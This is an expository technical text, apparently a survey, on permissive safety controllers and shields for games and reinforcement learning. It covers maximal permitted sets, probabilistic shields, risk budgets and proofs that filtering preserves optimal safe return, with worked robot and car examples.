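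They show that a game has a largest winning strategy only if it is in effect a safety game. Let W be the set of positions from which the controller can win, and suppose some infinite path stays in W but loses. For each finite beginning of this path, some winning strategy follows it and then switches to a strategy that wins from there. A largest winning strategy would have to allow all of these beginnings, and therefore the whole losing path. So if a largest winning strategy exists, every path that stays in W wins, and the controller only has to stay in W.

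Bernet and colleagues therefore settle for a permissive strategy, which only has to cover the memoryless winning strategies (those that look only at the current position). They prove that every parity game has a permissive strategy with finite memory.

One of their examples has three positions, which could be a depot, a workshop and a flooded corridor. From the depot, a robot can reach the workshop directly or through the corridor. At the workshop, it can stay or return to the depot. It may use the corridor only finitely many times. One maximal memoryless strategy forbids the corridor and allows every other move. Another allows the corridor but forbids leaving the workshop. Neither strategy contains the other, and allowing every move that either allows would let the robot keep passing through the corridor forever.

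For a robot that starts at the depot, a strategy with memory can cover both. It lets the robot return to the depot until it has used the corridor once, then keeps it at the workshop. A strategy that lets the robot return until the fifth use allows more, so this example has no largest strategy either.

The general construction also uses counters. For each odd priority, the strategy counts visits to positions with that priority and resets the count when a smaller priority appears. The count may not exceed the number of such positions. This limit is high enough for every memoryless winning strategy, because a run that returned to the same odd position without meeting a smaller priority could repeat the loop forever and lose. Once the state includes the counters, staying within the limits is a safety requirement, and the largest strategy that meets it is permissive in the original game. Computing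 this strategy takes time of order n^(d/2+1) for n positions and d priorities, which matched the best bound then known for the simpler task of finding the winning positions.

### Scoring what a controller blocks

Another way to choose among incomparable controllers is to score them. Bouyer and colleagues prove that every parity game has a controller with the lowest possible average weight of blocked moves per step. Deciding whether some controller achieves a given average is in both NP and coNP, so either answer, yes or no, has a short proof that a computer can check quickly.

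But the best controller may need unlimited memory. In one example, the system must visit a certain state again and again but can also stay where it is, and blocking the option to stay carries a penalty of 2. A controller can block it once every k steps and increase k after each visit. The visits never stop, but they become so rare that the average penalty is 0. For the robot at the door, the average penalty doesn't help in choosing n, because it is 0 for each of the controllers, which block waiting only once.

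Dräger and colleagues instead add up penalties for blocked actions, for systems with random transitions and controllers without memory. Their static score sums these penalties over all states. Their dynamic score is the worst-case expected total penalty during a run, so blocking an action in a rarely visited state adds little to it. In one example, a robot must reach its destination in at most 5 moves on average. If each blocked action carries a penalty of 1, the best controller blocks only the move north at one location and scores 1. If the limit rises to 16 moves, the controller can allow that move too and scores 0.

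Controllers that choose the permitted set at random can incur a lower penalty for forbidding actions than those that always permit the same set. Suppose one action earns a reward of 1, another earns nothing, and the expected reward must be at least 0.5. Forbidding the second action carries a penalty of 1. A fixed controller must always forbid it and incur the full penalty, but a randomised controller can forbid it half the time, for an expected penalty of 0.5.

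But with randomisation, a best score may not exist. A choice between waiting and going again proves this. Suppose a controller forbids waiting with probability ε at each step and otherwise permits both actions. However small ε is, every compliant policy eventually goes with probability 1. The static penalty is ε, so a smaller ε is always better, but with ε = 0 a policy could wait forever. A finite model has only finitely many fixed controllers, so a best fixed controller always exists.

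Finding a controller below a given penalty is NP-hard in all of these versions. The proof encodes the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. For fixed controllers the problem is in NP, so a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. For randomised ones, Dräger and colleagues show only that it can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. In practice, they use a standard optimisation solver, which produces better and better controllers. Each one is sound, so a designer can stop the solver early.

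### Conditions on the whole run

Strategy templates describe correct policies without giving a permitted set for each state. Anand, Baier and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates*, build them from conditions on the whole run:

- A policy must never take an unsafe action.
- It may take a co-live action only finitely often.
- If it keeps returning to states where a live group of actions is available, it must take some action from that group again and again.

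For the robot at the door, one live group containing only "go" is enough. A policy satisfies the template exactly when it does not wait forever, so the template covers every correct policy. No controller with permitted sets can do this. But a filter cannot enforce this condition one step at a time, because no finite amount of waiting violates it. Templates are more useful to a designer or program that selects a whole policy and can check it in advance.

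*Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023) gives an algorithm for turn-based games with requirements of the form "visit these states again and again". Its running time grows with the number of states times the number of transitions. The resulting template covers infinitely many winning strategies but can miss some.

Anand and colleagues extend templates to games in which both players move at once. In their example, two robots move around a small grid, and the first must get a green cell to itself. If the first robot's moves are predictable, the second can always prevent this, so the first must choose its direction at random.

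The template then has to restrict probabilities as well, because a positive chance of going at every step does not guarantee that a robot ever goes. Suppose the robot at the door goes with probability 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third, and so on. The chance that it waits forever is (3/4) × (8/9) × (15/16) × …, which equals 1/2. With probabilities 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, it eventually goes with probability 1. The difference is that these probabilities add up to infinity, while those in the first example have a finite sum. Anand and colleagues use whether the sum is infinite as the test for live groups. Their templates cover every winning strategy for safety requirements, but not for recurring goals.

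Templates for two requirements combine easily, since a policy can follow the conditions of both. The combination fails if it leaves a state without usable actions, or if one template rules out all the actions another requires. Anand and colleagues tested this on four games with at least 20 states each. When they added one randomly chosen recurring goal to an existing one, at most 36% of the combinations conflicted. Conflicts were more common when there were more goals, and when goals required the system to eventually stay within certain states.

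### Two cars at a crossing

There may also be no single largest permitted set when absolute safety is required but control is divided. Suppose two cars reach a crossing that has room for only one. Each can go or wait, and they collide only if both go. A single controller for both cars can permit the other three combinations, which form the largest safe set.

Now suppose each car has its own controller, and neither can observe what the other car chooses. If the first controller permits a set C₁ and the second a set C₂, every combination of an action from C₁ and an action from C₂ can occur. Both sets cannot contain "go". This leaves two maximal solutions:

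| | First car may | Second car may |
|---|---|---|
| First car has priority | go or wait | wait |
| Second car has priority | wait | go or wait |

Neither solution contains the other. Permitting every action that either solution permits would let the cars collide, and permitting only the actions they share would make both cars wait. If blocking either car carries the same penalty, the designers can't use penalties to choose between the solutions. They need a convention, such as a right-of-way rule, or a signal that both controllers can observe, such as a traffic light.

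### Supervisors with partial observation

A single supervisor has a similar problem if it can observe only part of the state. In the earlier example, a robot's controller cannot see which of two rooms the robot is in or what it does there. The only danger is that the robot walks into the second room and then jumps.

Suppose the controller also has a clock. For any n, it can permit only jumping for n steps, then either action for one step, and only walking after that. The robot is still in the first room when both actions become available, and it never jumps after that step. Each of these controllers is maximal. If it permitted walking any earlier, the robot could walk and then jump on the next step, and if it permitted jumping any later, the robot might already have walked. No two of these controllers are comparable. The controller that always permits only jumping is also maximal.

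The general condition in supervisory control theory is that a supervisor must make the same decision after any two event sequences that look the same to it. Two sets of acceptable sequences can each meet this condition, called observability, while their union does not. A stricter condition, normality, requires that sequences that look the same be either all acceptable or all unacceptable. Any union of sets that meet this condition also meets it, so there is a largest solution. Normality is too strict to be useful for the robot, because all sequences of two actions look the same and one of them, walking then jumping, is fatal.

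### A limit on the probability of failure

Absolute safety can forbid almost everything when every useful action carries a tiny risk, as with the car whose brakes might slip. A designer might instead accept failure with a probability of at most 10%, say. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, propose a test for each action. Let m(s) be the lowest probability of ever failing that any policy can achieve from state s, and let q(s, a) be the lowest that remains possible after action a:

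q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) m(s′), summed over the next states s′

Their δ-shield, for a number δ between 0 and 1, permits

C(s) = { a ∈ A : δ · q(s, a) ≤ m(s) }

With δ = 1, the shield permits only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it permits everything. With δ = 0.5, it permits actions up to twice as dangerous as the safest one. Jansen and colleagues make the test relative because in some states every action is dangerous and the agent must still act. The safest action always passes, so the permitted set is never empty. If a state has an action with no risk, the shield permits only risk-free actions there for any δ above 0.

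The test does not limit the total risk, as Heck and colleagues show with a small example. An agent chooses twice between a shortcut, which causes a failure with probability 0.1, and a harmless detour. It must then cross a final stretch that also carries a risk of 0.1. At each choice, the lowest possible risk is therefore 0.1. Taking the shortcut raises it to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, which is less than twice as much, so a shield with δ = 0.5 permits the shortcut both times. A policy that takes both shortcuts fails with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. With ten shortcuts, each would still pass the test, but a policy that took them all would fail with probability 0.69.

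Each test assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible from the next step on, and the agent can break this assumption every time. In this example, a shield that remembered the first shortcut could refuse the second, but memory does not solve the problem in general.

### Why safety and full permissiveness conflict

Heck and colleagues ask for a shield that turns every policy into one that stays within the risk limit and leaves unchanged every policy that already does. They prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model in which no shield can do both.

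Their example has five states. From the start, a coin toss sends the agent to a left room or a right room. In each room, the agent can play safe, which ends the run without failure, or gamble, which always leads to failure. The limit on the probability of failure is 0.5.

| Policy | Probability of failure | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble only in the left room | 0.5 | yes |
| Gamble only in the right room | 0.5 | yes |
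| Gamble in both rooms | 1 | no |

Suppose a shield gives both guarantees. It must not change the policy that gambles only in the left room or the policy that gambles only in the right room, so it permits the gamble in each room. Now apply the shield to the policy that gambles in both. In the left room, the shield receives the same input as before, namely that the agent started, went left and selected the gamble, so it permits the gamble. The same holds in the right room. The policy therefore runs unchanged and fails with probability 1, which contradicts the first guarantee.

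Remembering the whole run makes no difference, because a run that goes left contains no information about what the policy would have done on the right. As with the two cars at the crossing, the policy may take the risk in either room but not in both, and the decision in one room cannot depend on the decision in the other.

The same construction works for other limits. For a limit of 0.1, the agent reaches each room with probability 0.05, fails immediately with probability 0.05, and otherwise finishes safely. Gambling in one room gives a total risk of 0.10, which is within the limit, but gambling in both gives 0.15, which exceeds it. With a limit of 0, there is no conflict because gambling in even one room exceeds the limit.

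### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Since no shield can give both guarantees, Heck and colleagues define shields that give one of them in full. The optimistic shield assumes that the policy would have acted as safely as possible on every path the run did not take. It keeps a running total of the extra risk on the path it did take:

R = Σₖ Pₖ · ( q(sₖ, dₖ) − m(sₖ) )

Here dₖ is the policy's choice at step k, which may be a probability distribution over actions, and Pₖ is the probability of reaching that point by this path. The shield accepts a choice if R is at most the limit minus m(s₀), the lowest risk possible from the start. Otherwise, it permits only the safest actions. This shield never changes a policy that respects the limit, but it can also permit policies that exceed it. In the example with two rooms, gambling on the left adds 0.5 × 1 to R, as does gambling on the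 right. Each is just within the limit, so the shield permits both.

The pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behavior on all other paths. It adds up how much safer the policy has been than the worst policy, and permits a risky choice only when this total is large enough that the overall risk stays within the limit. Every policy under this shield is safe, but in the two rooms it forbids both gambles.

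The two shields also give different results for the shortcuts. Suppose the limit is 0.2 and the agent tosses a coin at the first choice to decide whether to take the shortcut. This policy adds 0.045 to the risk, and the optimistic shield permits it because it allows an extra 0.1. The pessimistic shield blocks it because it requires a policy to be at least 0.071 safer than the worst one, and this policy is only 0.0405 safer.

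A shield is saturated if it is safe but would become unsafe if it left any further policy unchanged. In the two-room example, one saturated shield permits gambling only on the left and another only on the right. Infinitely many others lie between them. For any p from 0 to 1, a shield can let the agent gamble with probability up to p on the left and up to 1 − p on the right, for a total risk of at most 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5. Heck and colleagues prove that every model has a saturated shield, but they have no general algorithm for computing one.

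Their offline method approaches one by starting with a shield that permits only the safest actions and going through a log of an agent's choices. It adds each choice to the permitted ones if the worst policy the shield would then allow is still within the risk limit. The order matters because adding a useless choice early can leave too little of the accepted risk to add a useful one later.

The online method does the same while the agent runs, but updates the shield only between episodes. The shield blocks a new risky choice the first time and may permit it from the next episode on. Updating immediately would be unsafe because, in the two-room example, the shield would permit a gamble in whichever room the coin sent the agent to.

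### How much the shields allowed in tests

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on a slippery corridor with a pit, two drone-delivery grids, and a device that must serve requests before its battery runs out. The models had between 15 and about 87,000 states. The tests used three agents: a greedy one that ignored safety, a timid one that had learned to prefer safe choices, and one that chose at random.

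Each table entry gives the probability of failure, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The classical shield is the one for absolute safety. At each step, the "additive δ" shield limits the increase in risk instead of the ratio. The memoryless shield is a version of the offline shield that depends only on the current state.

| Model and agent | Limit | Classical | Additive δ | Online | Offline | Memoryless |
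|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy | 10% | 0%, 2% | 0%, 2% | 10%, 20% | 10%, 20% | 0%, 2% |
| Corridor, greedy | 20% | 0%, 2% | 12.5%, 74% | 12.5%, 94% | 12.5%, 97% | 12.5%, 74% |
| Battery, greedy | 5% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 4.7%, 84% | 5%, 85% | 4.4%, 84% |
| Battery, random | 20% | 0%, 80% | 13.1%, 100% | 0.5%, 83% | 0.6%, 84% | 13.1%, 100% |
| Smaller drone grid, greedy | 20% | 0%, 21% | 24%, 100% | 16%, 54% | 20%, 66% | 5.4%, 24% |
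| Smaller drone grid, random | 5% | 0%, 72% | 5.2%, 84% | 0%, 72% | 0%, 72% | 0.6%, 75% |

The corridor results show that a classical shield can restrict an agent far more than necessary. Without any shield, the greedy agent fell into the pit 12.5% of the time, already within the 20% limit. At that limit, the classical shield still blocked 98% of the agent's choices, while the offline shield blocked 3%. At the 10% limit, the agent did need a shield, and the online and offline shields allowed about ten times as many choices as the classical one.

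The additive δ-shield often blocked too little or too much. For the greedy agent with the battery, it blocked nothing, and the risk was almost ten times the limit. At the 10% limit in the corridor, it blocked as much as the classical shield did.

For the random drone, the online and offline shields allowed no more choices than the classical shield, because they add choices one history at a time and a random agent rarely repeats a history. The memoryless shield generalises from one history to all others that end in the same state, which helped with the battery but not in the corridor at the 10% limit. The pessimistic shield was too restrictive, and the optimistic one was no better than the additive δ-shield.

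The constructed shields were slower than the classical one but still practical. In the speed tests, the online shield handled at least 700 queries a second, compared with more than 2,000 for the classical shield. No shield needed more than 500 megabytes of extra memory. In most cases, the offline shield came close to its final permissiveness after about 40,000 construction steps.

### Dividing a risk budget

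*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) proves that its shield is sound, meaning that every policy that complies with it respects the risk limit. It also proves that the shield is optimal, meaning that for every policy that respects the limit, some compliant policy earns at least as much reward, up to a small error that disappears under certain conditions. These results appear to contradict the impossibility theorem.

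The two results are compatible because this shield receives more information. Each state comes with a risk budget y, the probability of failure that the policy may still spend. At the start, y equals the limit. At each step, the learner chooses an action a and also a function v that assigns a budget to every possible next state. If the learner draws the pair (a, v) from a distribution ρ, the shield permits ρ when

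E₍ₐ,ᵥ₎ [ max Σ T(s, a, s′) v(s′) ] ≤ y

The sum runs over the next states s′. The maximum is taken over all transition probabilities consistent with what is known, so the method can use probabilities estimated from data. If the probabilities are known exactly, the maximum has no effect, and the average budget after the step must not exceed the budget before it. Each next state s′ must also receive a budget of at least β(s′), an upper bound on the lowest failure probability achievable from s′. For a failure state, β(s′) is 1.

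Suppose an agent has a budget of 0.10 and considers an action that leads to state A with probability 0.8 and to state B with probability 0.2. The minimum budgets are 0.02 for A and 0.30 for B. The action therefore needs at least 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.076, so the shield can permit it with 0.024 left over. The learner can use all of the remainder to raise A's budget to 0.05 (0.8 × 0.03 = 0.024) or B's budget to 0.42 (0.2 × 0.12 = 0.024). It can also divide the remainder between them, but it cannot give both states these higher budgets.

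The rule is sound because the expected budget never rises and every failure state has a budget of 1, so the probability of failure cannot exceed the initial budget. A learner that follows the rule also always has a permitted action, since in each state at least one action fits within the budget when every next state receives its minimum.

In the example with two rooms, the learner starts with a budget of 0.5 and must divide it before the coin toss. It can give the left room 1 and the right room 0, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and may then gamble only on the left. It can also do the reverse, or give the rooms 0.6 and 0.4 and gamble with those probabilities. It cannot give both rooms 1, because the average would be 1. The shield can therefore reject the policy that gambles in both rooms before the coin toss, when Heck and colleagues' shields still have no information about either gamble.

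The rule excludes no safe policy when the probabilities are known and β is exact. For any policy that respects the limit, we can give each next state a budget equal to the policy's probability of failing from there. These budgets average to the policy's current probability of failure, which is at most y, so the shield permits every step.

If β is too high, some of these budgets may fall below the minimum, and the learner may lose some reward. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues bound the loss for total rewards between −B and B by 2Bε, where

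ε = e / (e + p − β(s₀))

Here e is the largest error in β, and p is the limit on the probability of failure. If e is 0.01 and the gap between p and β(s₀) is 0.09, then ε is 0.1 and the loss is at most 0.2B. If the shield uses a simplified model, the result also requires that each sequence of simplified states and actions correspond to only one sequence in the real system. Otherwise, a policy could take different risks in situations that the simplified model doesn't distinguish.

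These guarantees make the learner's decision harder, because it has to choose a budget for every possible next state as well as an action. In practice, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a heuristic to choose the budgets, so a learner may not find the best compliant policy even though the shield permits it. An existing policy that outputs only actions cannot use this shield until someone supplies the budgets, for example by calculating the policy's probability of failure from every state it might reach.

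## Proofs about learning: what a restricted choice costs the task

Confining a learner to permitted actions could leave it with a worse policy or make it take longer to find a good one. The existing proofs deal almost entirely with the first problem. They show that a learner can still reach the best safe policy under absolute safety if the permitted sets are large enough and the learner trains with the restriction in place.

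### Learner, shield and environment as one process

Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a score for each action in each state and adjusts it whenever the agent tries that action there. In a finite MDP, the scores converge to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the adjustments shrink at a suitable rate. With a shield, the learner no longer acts directly on the environment, so it isn't obvious that this result still applies.

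Alshiekh and colleagues argued in 2017 that a learning algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges with a shield. They treat the environment's state and the shield's state as a single combined state. If the shield lists the permitted actions, the learner can choose only from those. If it corrects actions instead, a refused action has the same effect as its substitute. Either way, the next combined state depends only on the current one and the learner's choice. The combination, known as a product MDP, is therefore an ordinary MDP, so the algorithm still converges.

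The argument requires the learner to observe q as well as s, as in the water-tank example. Otherwise, what happens next can depend on more than the learner's state and action, and the convergence results don't apply.

The rule for choosing substitutes must also stay fixed during training. The shield may draw a safe action at random, with probabilities that depend on s, q and the learner's proposal, but if those probabilities changed, the same proposal in the same pair could have a different effect later in training.

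This argument shows that learning converges in the combined process, but it doesn't compare the result with the best safe policy in the original environment. The comparison is easy for a shield that lists exactly the actions in C\*, because every policy that is certain to stay safe from every state in W complies with C\*, so the learner can choose any of them.

Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, state a similar result for a system that replaces actions. Their agent learns from images, in which an object detector locates the safety-relevant objects. A verified monitor tests each proposed action, and the system replaces any action that fails with one drawn uniformly from those that pass. Their theorem is that a learner that would find the best policy without the monitor finds the best safe policy with it. Random substitution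 doesn't prevent this, because proposing a refused action yields the average value of the safe actions, which can't exceed the value of the best one. But "safe" here means that the monitor permits the action, so an overcautious monitor lowers the best result available.

### The filtered MDP

In October 2025, Oh and colleagues proved a theorem that compares the learner with the best of all policies that never fail. It covers continuous states and actions as well as finite models. The proof uses the largest safe set W and a perfect filter φ, which always returns a permitted action and never changes one that is already permitted. The filtered MDP has the states in W and all the original actions, with new transition probabilities and rewards:

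T_φ(s, a, s′) = T(s, φ(s, a), s′)

R_φ(s, a, s′) = R(s, φ(s, a), s′)

The learner may choose any action, but the outcome depends on the action the filter sends. For the car at d = 3 and v = 2, suppose the filter replaces "accelerate" with "hold". The learner still has three actions, but "accelerate" and "hold" now have the same effect.

The theorem makes three claims:

- **Safe learning.** Whatever policies the learner tries during training, the system stays in W.
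- **Convergence.** An algorithm that converges on discounted MDPs with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered MDP.
- **Optimality.** If a policy's value in the filtered MDP is within ε of the best possible, running it through the same filter gives a safe policy whose value is within ε of the best safe policy's.

The first claim follows from the same induction that proves C\* safe. The proof of the second resembles the 2017 argument, because the filtered MDP is an ordinary MDP. The algorithm's own conditions, such as enough exploration, must still hold.

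The third claim rests on the Bellman equation, which expresses the best value of a state through the best values of the states that can follow it. In the filtered MDP, the equation is

V(s) = max over a in A of Σ T(s, φ(s, a), s′) [ R(s, φ(s, a), s′) + γV(s′) ]

For an agent in the original MDP that chooses only permitted actions, it is

V(s) = max over b in C\*(s) of Σ T(s, b, s′) [ R(s, b, s′) + γV(s′) ]

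Both sums run over the next states s′. The proof then has four steps:

1. Any action a that goes through the filter has the effect of some permitted action b = φ(s, a). The first maximum therefore can't exceed the second.
2. Any permitted action b is still available in the filtered MDP, because φ(s, b) = b. The first maximum therefore can't be smaller than the second.
3. The two equations are the same. Applying the right-hand side to two different value functions shrinks the largest gap between them by at least a factor of γ, so only one bounded function can solve the equation. The best values are therefore equal in every state in W.
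4. The actions that the filter sends form a policy of their own, which complies with C\*. It earns the same rewards in the original MDP as the learner's policy earns in the filtered one. If the learner's policy is within ε of the best, so is this one.

For the car at d = 3 and v = 2, the first maximum is over the values of hold, hold and brake, and the second is over the values of hold and brake. The two maxima are equal because repeating a value doesn't change the maximum.

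Oh and colleagues present this as the first proof that a sufficiently permissive filter doesn't lower the return a learner can eventually reach. They distinguish it from Hunt and colleagues' theorem because the earlier work did not identify the largest safe set. The result is an advance, but a narrower one than "first" suggests, because in a finite model the 2017 argument and the fact that C\* permits every safe action already give the same conclusion for a shield that lists permitted actions.

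### Testing the assumptions

The theorem requires every training episode to start in W. Outside W, no policy is certain to avoid failure, so no filter can guarantee safety. Researchers can set the starting state in a simulator, but someone has to put a physical robot in a safe state before each episode.

Rewards must be bounded so that values are finite and the Bellman equation has only one bounded solution. This excludes a reward of minus infinity for a crash, but the filtered MDP doesn't need one because it contains no crashes.

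The convergence proof requires a filter that does not change over time. Suppose that halfway through training, the filter starts to replace "accelerate" at d = 3 and v = 2 with "brake" instead of "hold". The best achievable value stays the same, since every perfect filter leads to the same Bellman equation. But the learner's score for "accelerate" is still based on "hold", so the proof no longer applies. If the permitted sets themselves change as data arrive, the best achievable value can change too.

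The same filter must remain in place after training, because training does not discourage the learner from proposing actions that the filter refuses. At d = 3 and v = 2, "accelerate" and "hold" have the same value in the filtered MDP, so the final policy may propose either. Without the filter, a car that proposed "accelerate" would reach the wall at speed 3 and crash on the next step. Replacing the filter with another perfect one would keep the car safe but could slow it down. For a car starting from rest at d = 6, a filter that returned "brake" at d = 3 and v = 2 would lengthen the trip from four steps to at least five.

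A penalty for each refused action can break the tie. If the designer subtracts it from the substitute's reward, the best achievable value doesn't change, because the learner can avoid the penalty by proposing the permitted action itself. Every optimal policy then proposes only permitted actions in the states it visits. However, a trained policy is usually only close to optimal. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that a learner punished for proposing unsafe actions may still have unsafe actions in its final policy, so they keep the shield on after training.

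### The cost of a set that is too small

The remaining assumption is that the filter uses the largest safe set. With a smaller safe set, the system is still safe and the learner still converges, but only to the best policy that set allows. The table gives the fastest trips to the wall (d = 0) for a car that starts at rest. The numbers in brackets are the cells covered in each step.

| Restriction | From d = 6 | From d = 12 |
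|---|---|---|
| None | 3 steps (1, 2, 3), then a crash | 5 steps (1, 2, 3, 3, 3), then a crash |
| Largest permitted set | 4 steps (1, 2, 2, 1) | 6 steps (1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1) |
| The same, with a speed limit of 2 | 4 steps (1, 2, 2, 1) | 7 steps (1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1) |
| The same, with a speed limit of 1 | 6 steps (1 each) | 12 steps (1 each) |

Suppose the car earns a reward of 1 when it arrives and nothing otherwise, with γ = 0.9. From d = 6, the best policy under the largest permitted set is worth 0.9³ = 0.729. With a speed limit of 1, the best is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.590, or 19% less. Training cannot recover this loss, because the speed limit rules out the faster policies.

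A speed limit of 2 doesn't lengthen the trip from d = 6, since the fastest safe trip never exceeds it, but it adds one step to the trip from d = 12. For a single task, a filter therefore only has to permit every action of one best safe policy. But the designer of a general-purpose filter doesn't know the future tasks. If a smaller set leaves out a safe action, some task rewards exactly that action, so only the largest set of safe actions avoids a loss on every task.

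Oh and colleagues therefore recommend training and deploying with the most permissive filter available. This advice applies only when choosing among safe filters. A filter that permits an action that may lead outside W is more permissive than a perfect one, but it doesn't guarantee safe learning.

The first row of the table shows why the theorem can't guarantee a return as high as an unconstrained agent's. Without a filter, the car arrives in three steps and earns 0.81, and the reward function doesn't account for the crash that follows. The difference between 0.81 and 0.729 comes from the safety requirement itself, so no method that guarantees safety can avoid it. In a test environment built by Hunt and colleagues, the agent earns rewards for cleaning up messes, and new messes appear whenever it hits an obstacle. An unconstrained learner could similarly earn more reward there by colliding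 with obstacles. In Oh and colleagues' simulated tests, filtered agents matched or beat unfiltered ones, but this is an empirical result for those tasks and doesn't follow from the theorem.

### Equal optima, different learning speeds

Oh and colleagues leave the speed of convergence to future work. Two problems can have the same best policy and still differ greatly in how hard that policy is to find.

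The way a designer applies the permitted sets can change how much the agent has to learn. In the car's six states with v = 2 and d from 1 to 6, a learner that is given the permitted sets has 11 scores to estimate. A learner behind a filter has 18, because each refused action has a score too. The extra scores needn't slow learning much if the filter reports which action it sent, since the learner can then update the scores of the refused action and its substitute together. A filter can also save time by preventing crashes that would end an episode early.

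Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, prove a related result for filters that return the nearest safe action: the best achievable value is the same whether the designer treats the filter as part of the environment or as part of the policy. They add that this is of limited practical use for continuous states and actions, where algorithms rarely find an optimal policy. The filter can map several unsafe proposals to the same safe action, so the learner may get no information about which direction to adjust its proposal.

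### Which objections survive

Before the 2025 theorem, several papers reported or assumed that filtering reduces performance. Oh and colleagues cite one of them, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020), which considers a policy that learns without regard to the filter. The filter then replaces each unsafe action with the nearest safe one, and the result is safe but generally not optimal.

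For example, suppose a car is 150 metres from a traffic light that will be red from 12 to 18 seconds from now. At 15 metres per second, the car would pass the light after 10 seconds, but its safety controller permits at most 10 metres per second. A filter that returns the permitted speed nearest to the proposed one would set the speed to 10, and the car would arrive after 15 seconds and have to stop. At 8 metres per second, it would arrive after almost 19 seconds and drive through. If the task is to avoid stopping, 8 is better than 10, but the filter will never return 8 when the proposed speed is 15.

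This objection still holds, and it doesn't conflict with the theorem. The filter acts throughout training. Oh and colleagues call their task policy "agnostic" to the filter only in the sense that the algorithm needs no information about it. A learner in the filtered MDP would find that proposing 15 leads to a stop and that proposing 8 doesn't.

Gros and colleagues also give a remedy for Q-learning. If the scores are correct for all permitted actions, choosing the best-scoring permitted action gives an optimal safe policy. The choice has to stay restricted to permitted actions, because the scores of forbidden actions may be wrong and a forbidden action may score highest.

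Another objection is that a policy that doesn't account for its filter may keep proposing unsafe actions. The filter then overrides it repeatedly, and the system swings back and forth, which engineers call chattering. This is a risk when someone adds a filter to a finished policy. In the filtered MDP, chattering lowers the return if it slows the task down, so an optimal policy avoids it whenever a better safe alternative exists. But if the reward doesn't penalize wear or discomfort, even an optimal policy may chatter.

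A filter does not necessarily lower the best return a safe learner can reach. The losses come from permitted sets that are too small, policies trained without the filter, and learning that stops short of the optimum.

### Separating safety from performance

The theorem supports having one team build the filter while others train policies for any number of tasks. According to Oh and colleagues, this works as long as the transition probabilities and failure states stay the same.

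Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, give another argument for the separation: finding the safe actions is easier than finding the best one, because safety is a yes-or-no question. In their simplest case, an agent chooses among machines, some of which can cause damage, and discards a machine the first time it causes damage. The agent never discards a harmless machine, and if it keeps trying all the remaining machines, it finds every harmful one in finite expected time.

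*Assured RL* (2020) expresses the separation in a formula by adding a second term to an action's value. This term is 0 if the policy stays safe after that action and minus infinity if it doesn't. A learner can estimate this term from reports of damage alone, without knowing the reward. Ordinary rewards must be bounded, so that no reward can offset the infinite penalty.

Castellano and colleagues acknowledge that learning safety this way requires some damage. The agent discards a machine that causes damage 1% of the time after 100 uses on average, and a long run without damage doesn't prove that a machine is safe. The separation is therefore most useful when a model of the dangers is available before training, as the theorem assumes with its perfect filter.

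The separation is harder to maintain when some risk is acceptable. In Heck and colleagues' example with two rooms, a safe shield can permit the gamble in either room, but not in both. Suppose the gamble earns 1 on the left and 10 on the right. The agent reaches each room half the time, so a shield that permits only the left gamble allows an expected reward of 0.5, and one that permits only the right gamble allows 5. Choosing the better shield requires knowing about the task, which the safety controller is not supposed to need.

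A risk budget restores the separation, because the learner decides where to take the risk. But the result depends on how accurately the designer estimates the lowest achievable risk. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use an estimate that is never too low, so errors reduce reward rather than safety. If the reward at each step is between −Z and Z, the loss is at most 2Zε/(1 − γ), where ε is the same error term as in their bound for total rewards.

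*ProSh* (2025) makes the opposite trade in one of its results, which concerns a limit d on expected cost. If Δ is the largest error in the learned cost estimates, an initial budget of d + 2Δ is enough to include a policy as good as the best one within the limit. But the actual cost may then be as high as

d + 2Δ + Δ/(1 − γ_c)

where γ_c is the discount factor for costs. With d = 0.1, Δ = 0.001 and γ_c = 0.99, this comes to 0.202, about twice the limit. A smaller initial budget can keep the cost within the limit during training, but the result no longer guarantees that the best policy is available.

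## Sets computed from a model and checked by proof

Separating safety from the task also reduces what engineers have to prove. A proof that a safety controller is sound covers every policy that complies with it, including policies not yet trained, so engineers do not need a separate proof for each one.

### One proof for every compliant policy

Suppose a neural network steers a delivery robot, and an engineer proves that this network never drives the robot into a wall. The proof depends on the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. If the company retrains the network on new routes, the weights change and the engineer needs a new proof. A proof about permitted sets doesn't involve the weights, so it still holds if the company retrains the network or replaces it with a different program. This is why Oh and colleagues can guarantee safety during training, when every update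 changes the policy.

The engineer needs a new proof only if the facts behind the old one change, such as the strength of the brakes, the range of possible commands or the list of failure states. For example, Hunt and colleagues used the same model of a ground robot for two of their simulated tasks, reaching a goal and cleaning up messes. Other researchers had verified that model in 2013.

While the system runs, a program still has to check that each chosen action belongs to the permitted set. This is usually a small calculation. For the car with whole-number speeds, the program compares d with v′(v′ + 1)/2. The check is only as accurate as the measurement of the current state, and the program must apply the same rule that the engineer proved.

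### When states are continuous

In a finite model, the backward algorithm finds the permitted sets directly. Most machines have continuous positions and speeds, so they have infinitely many states and need other methods.

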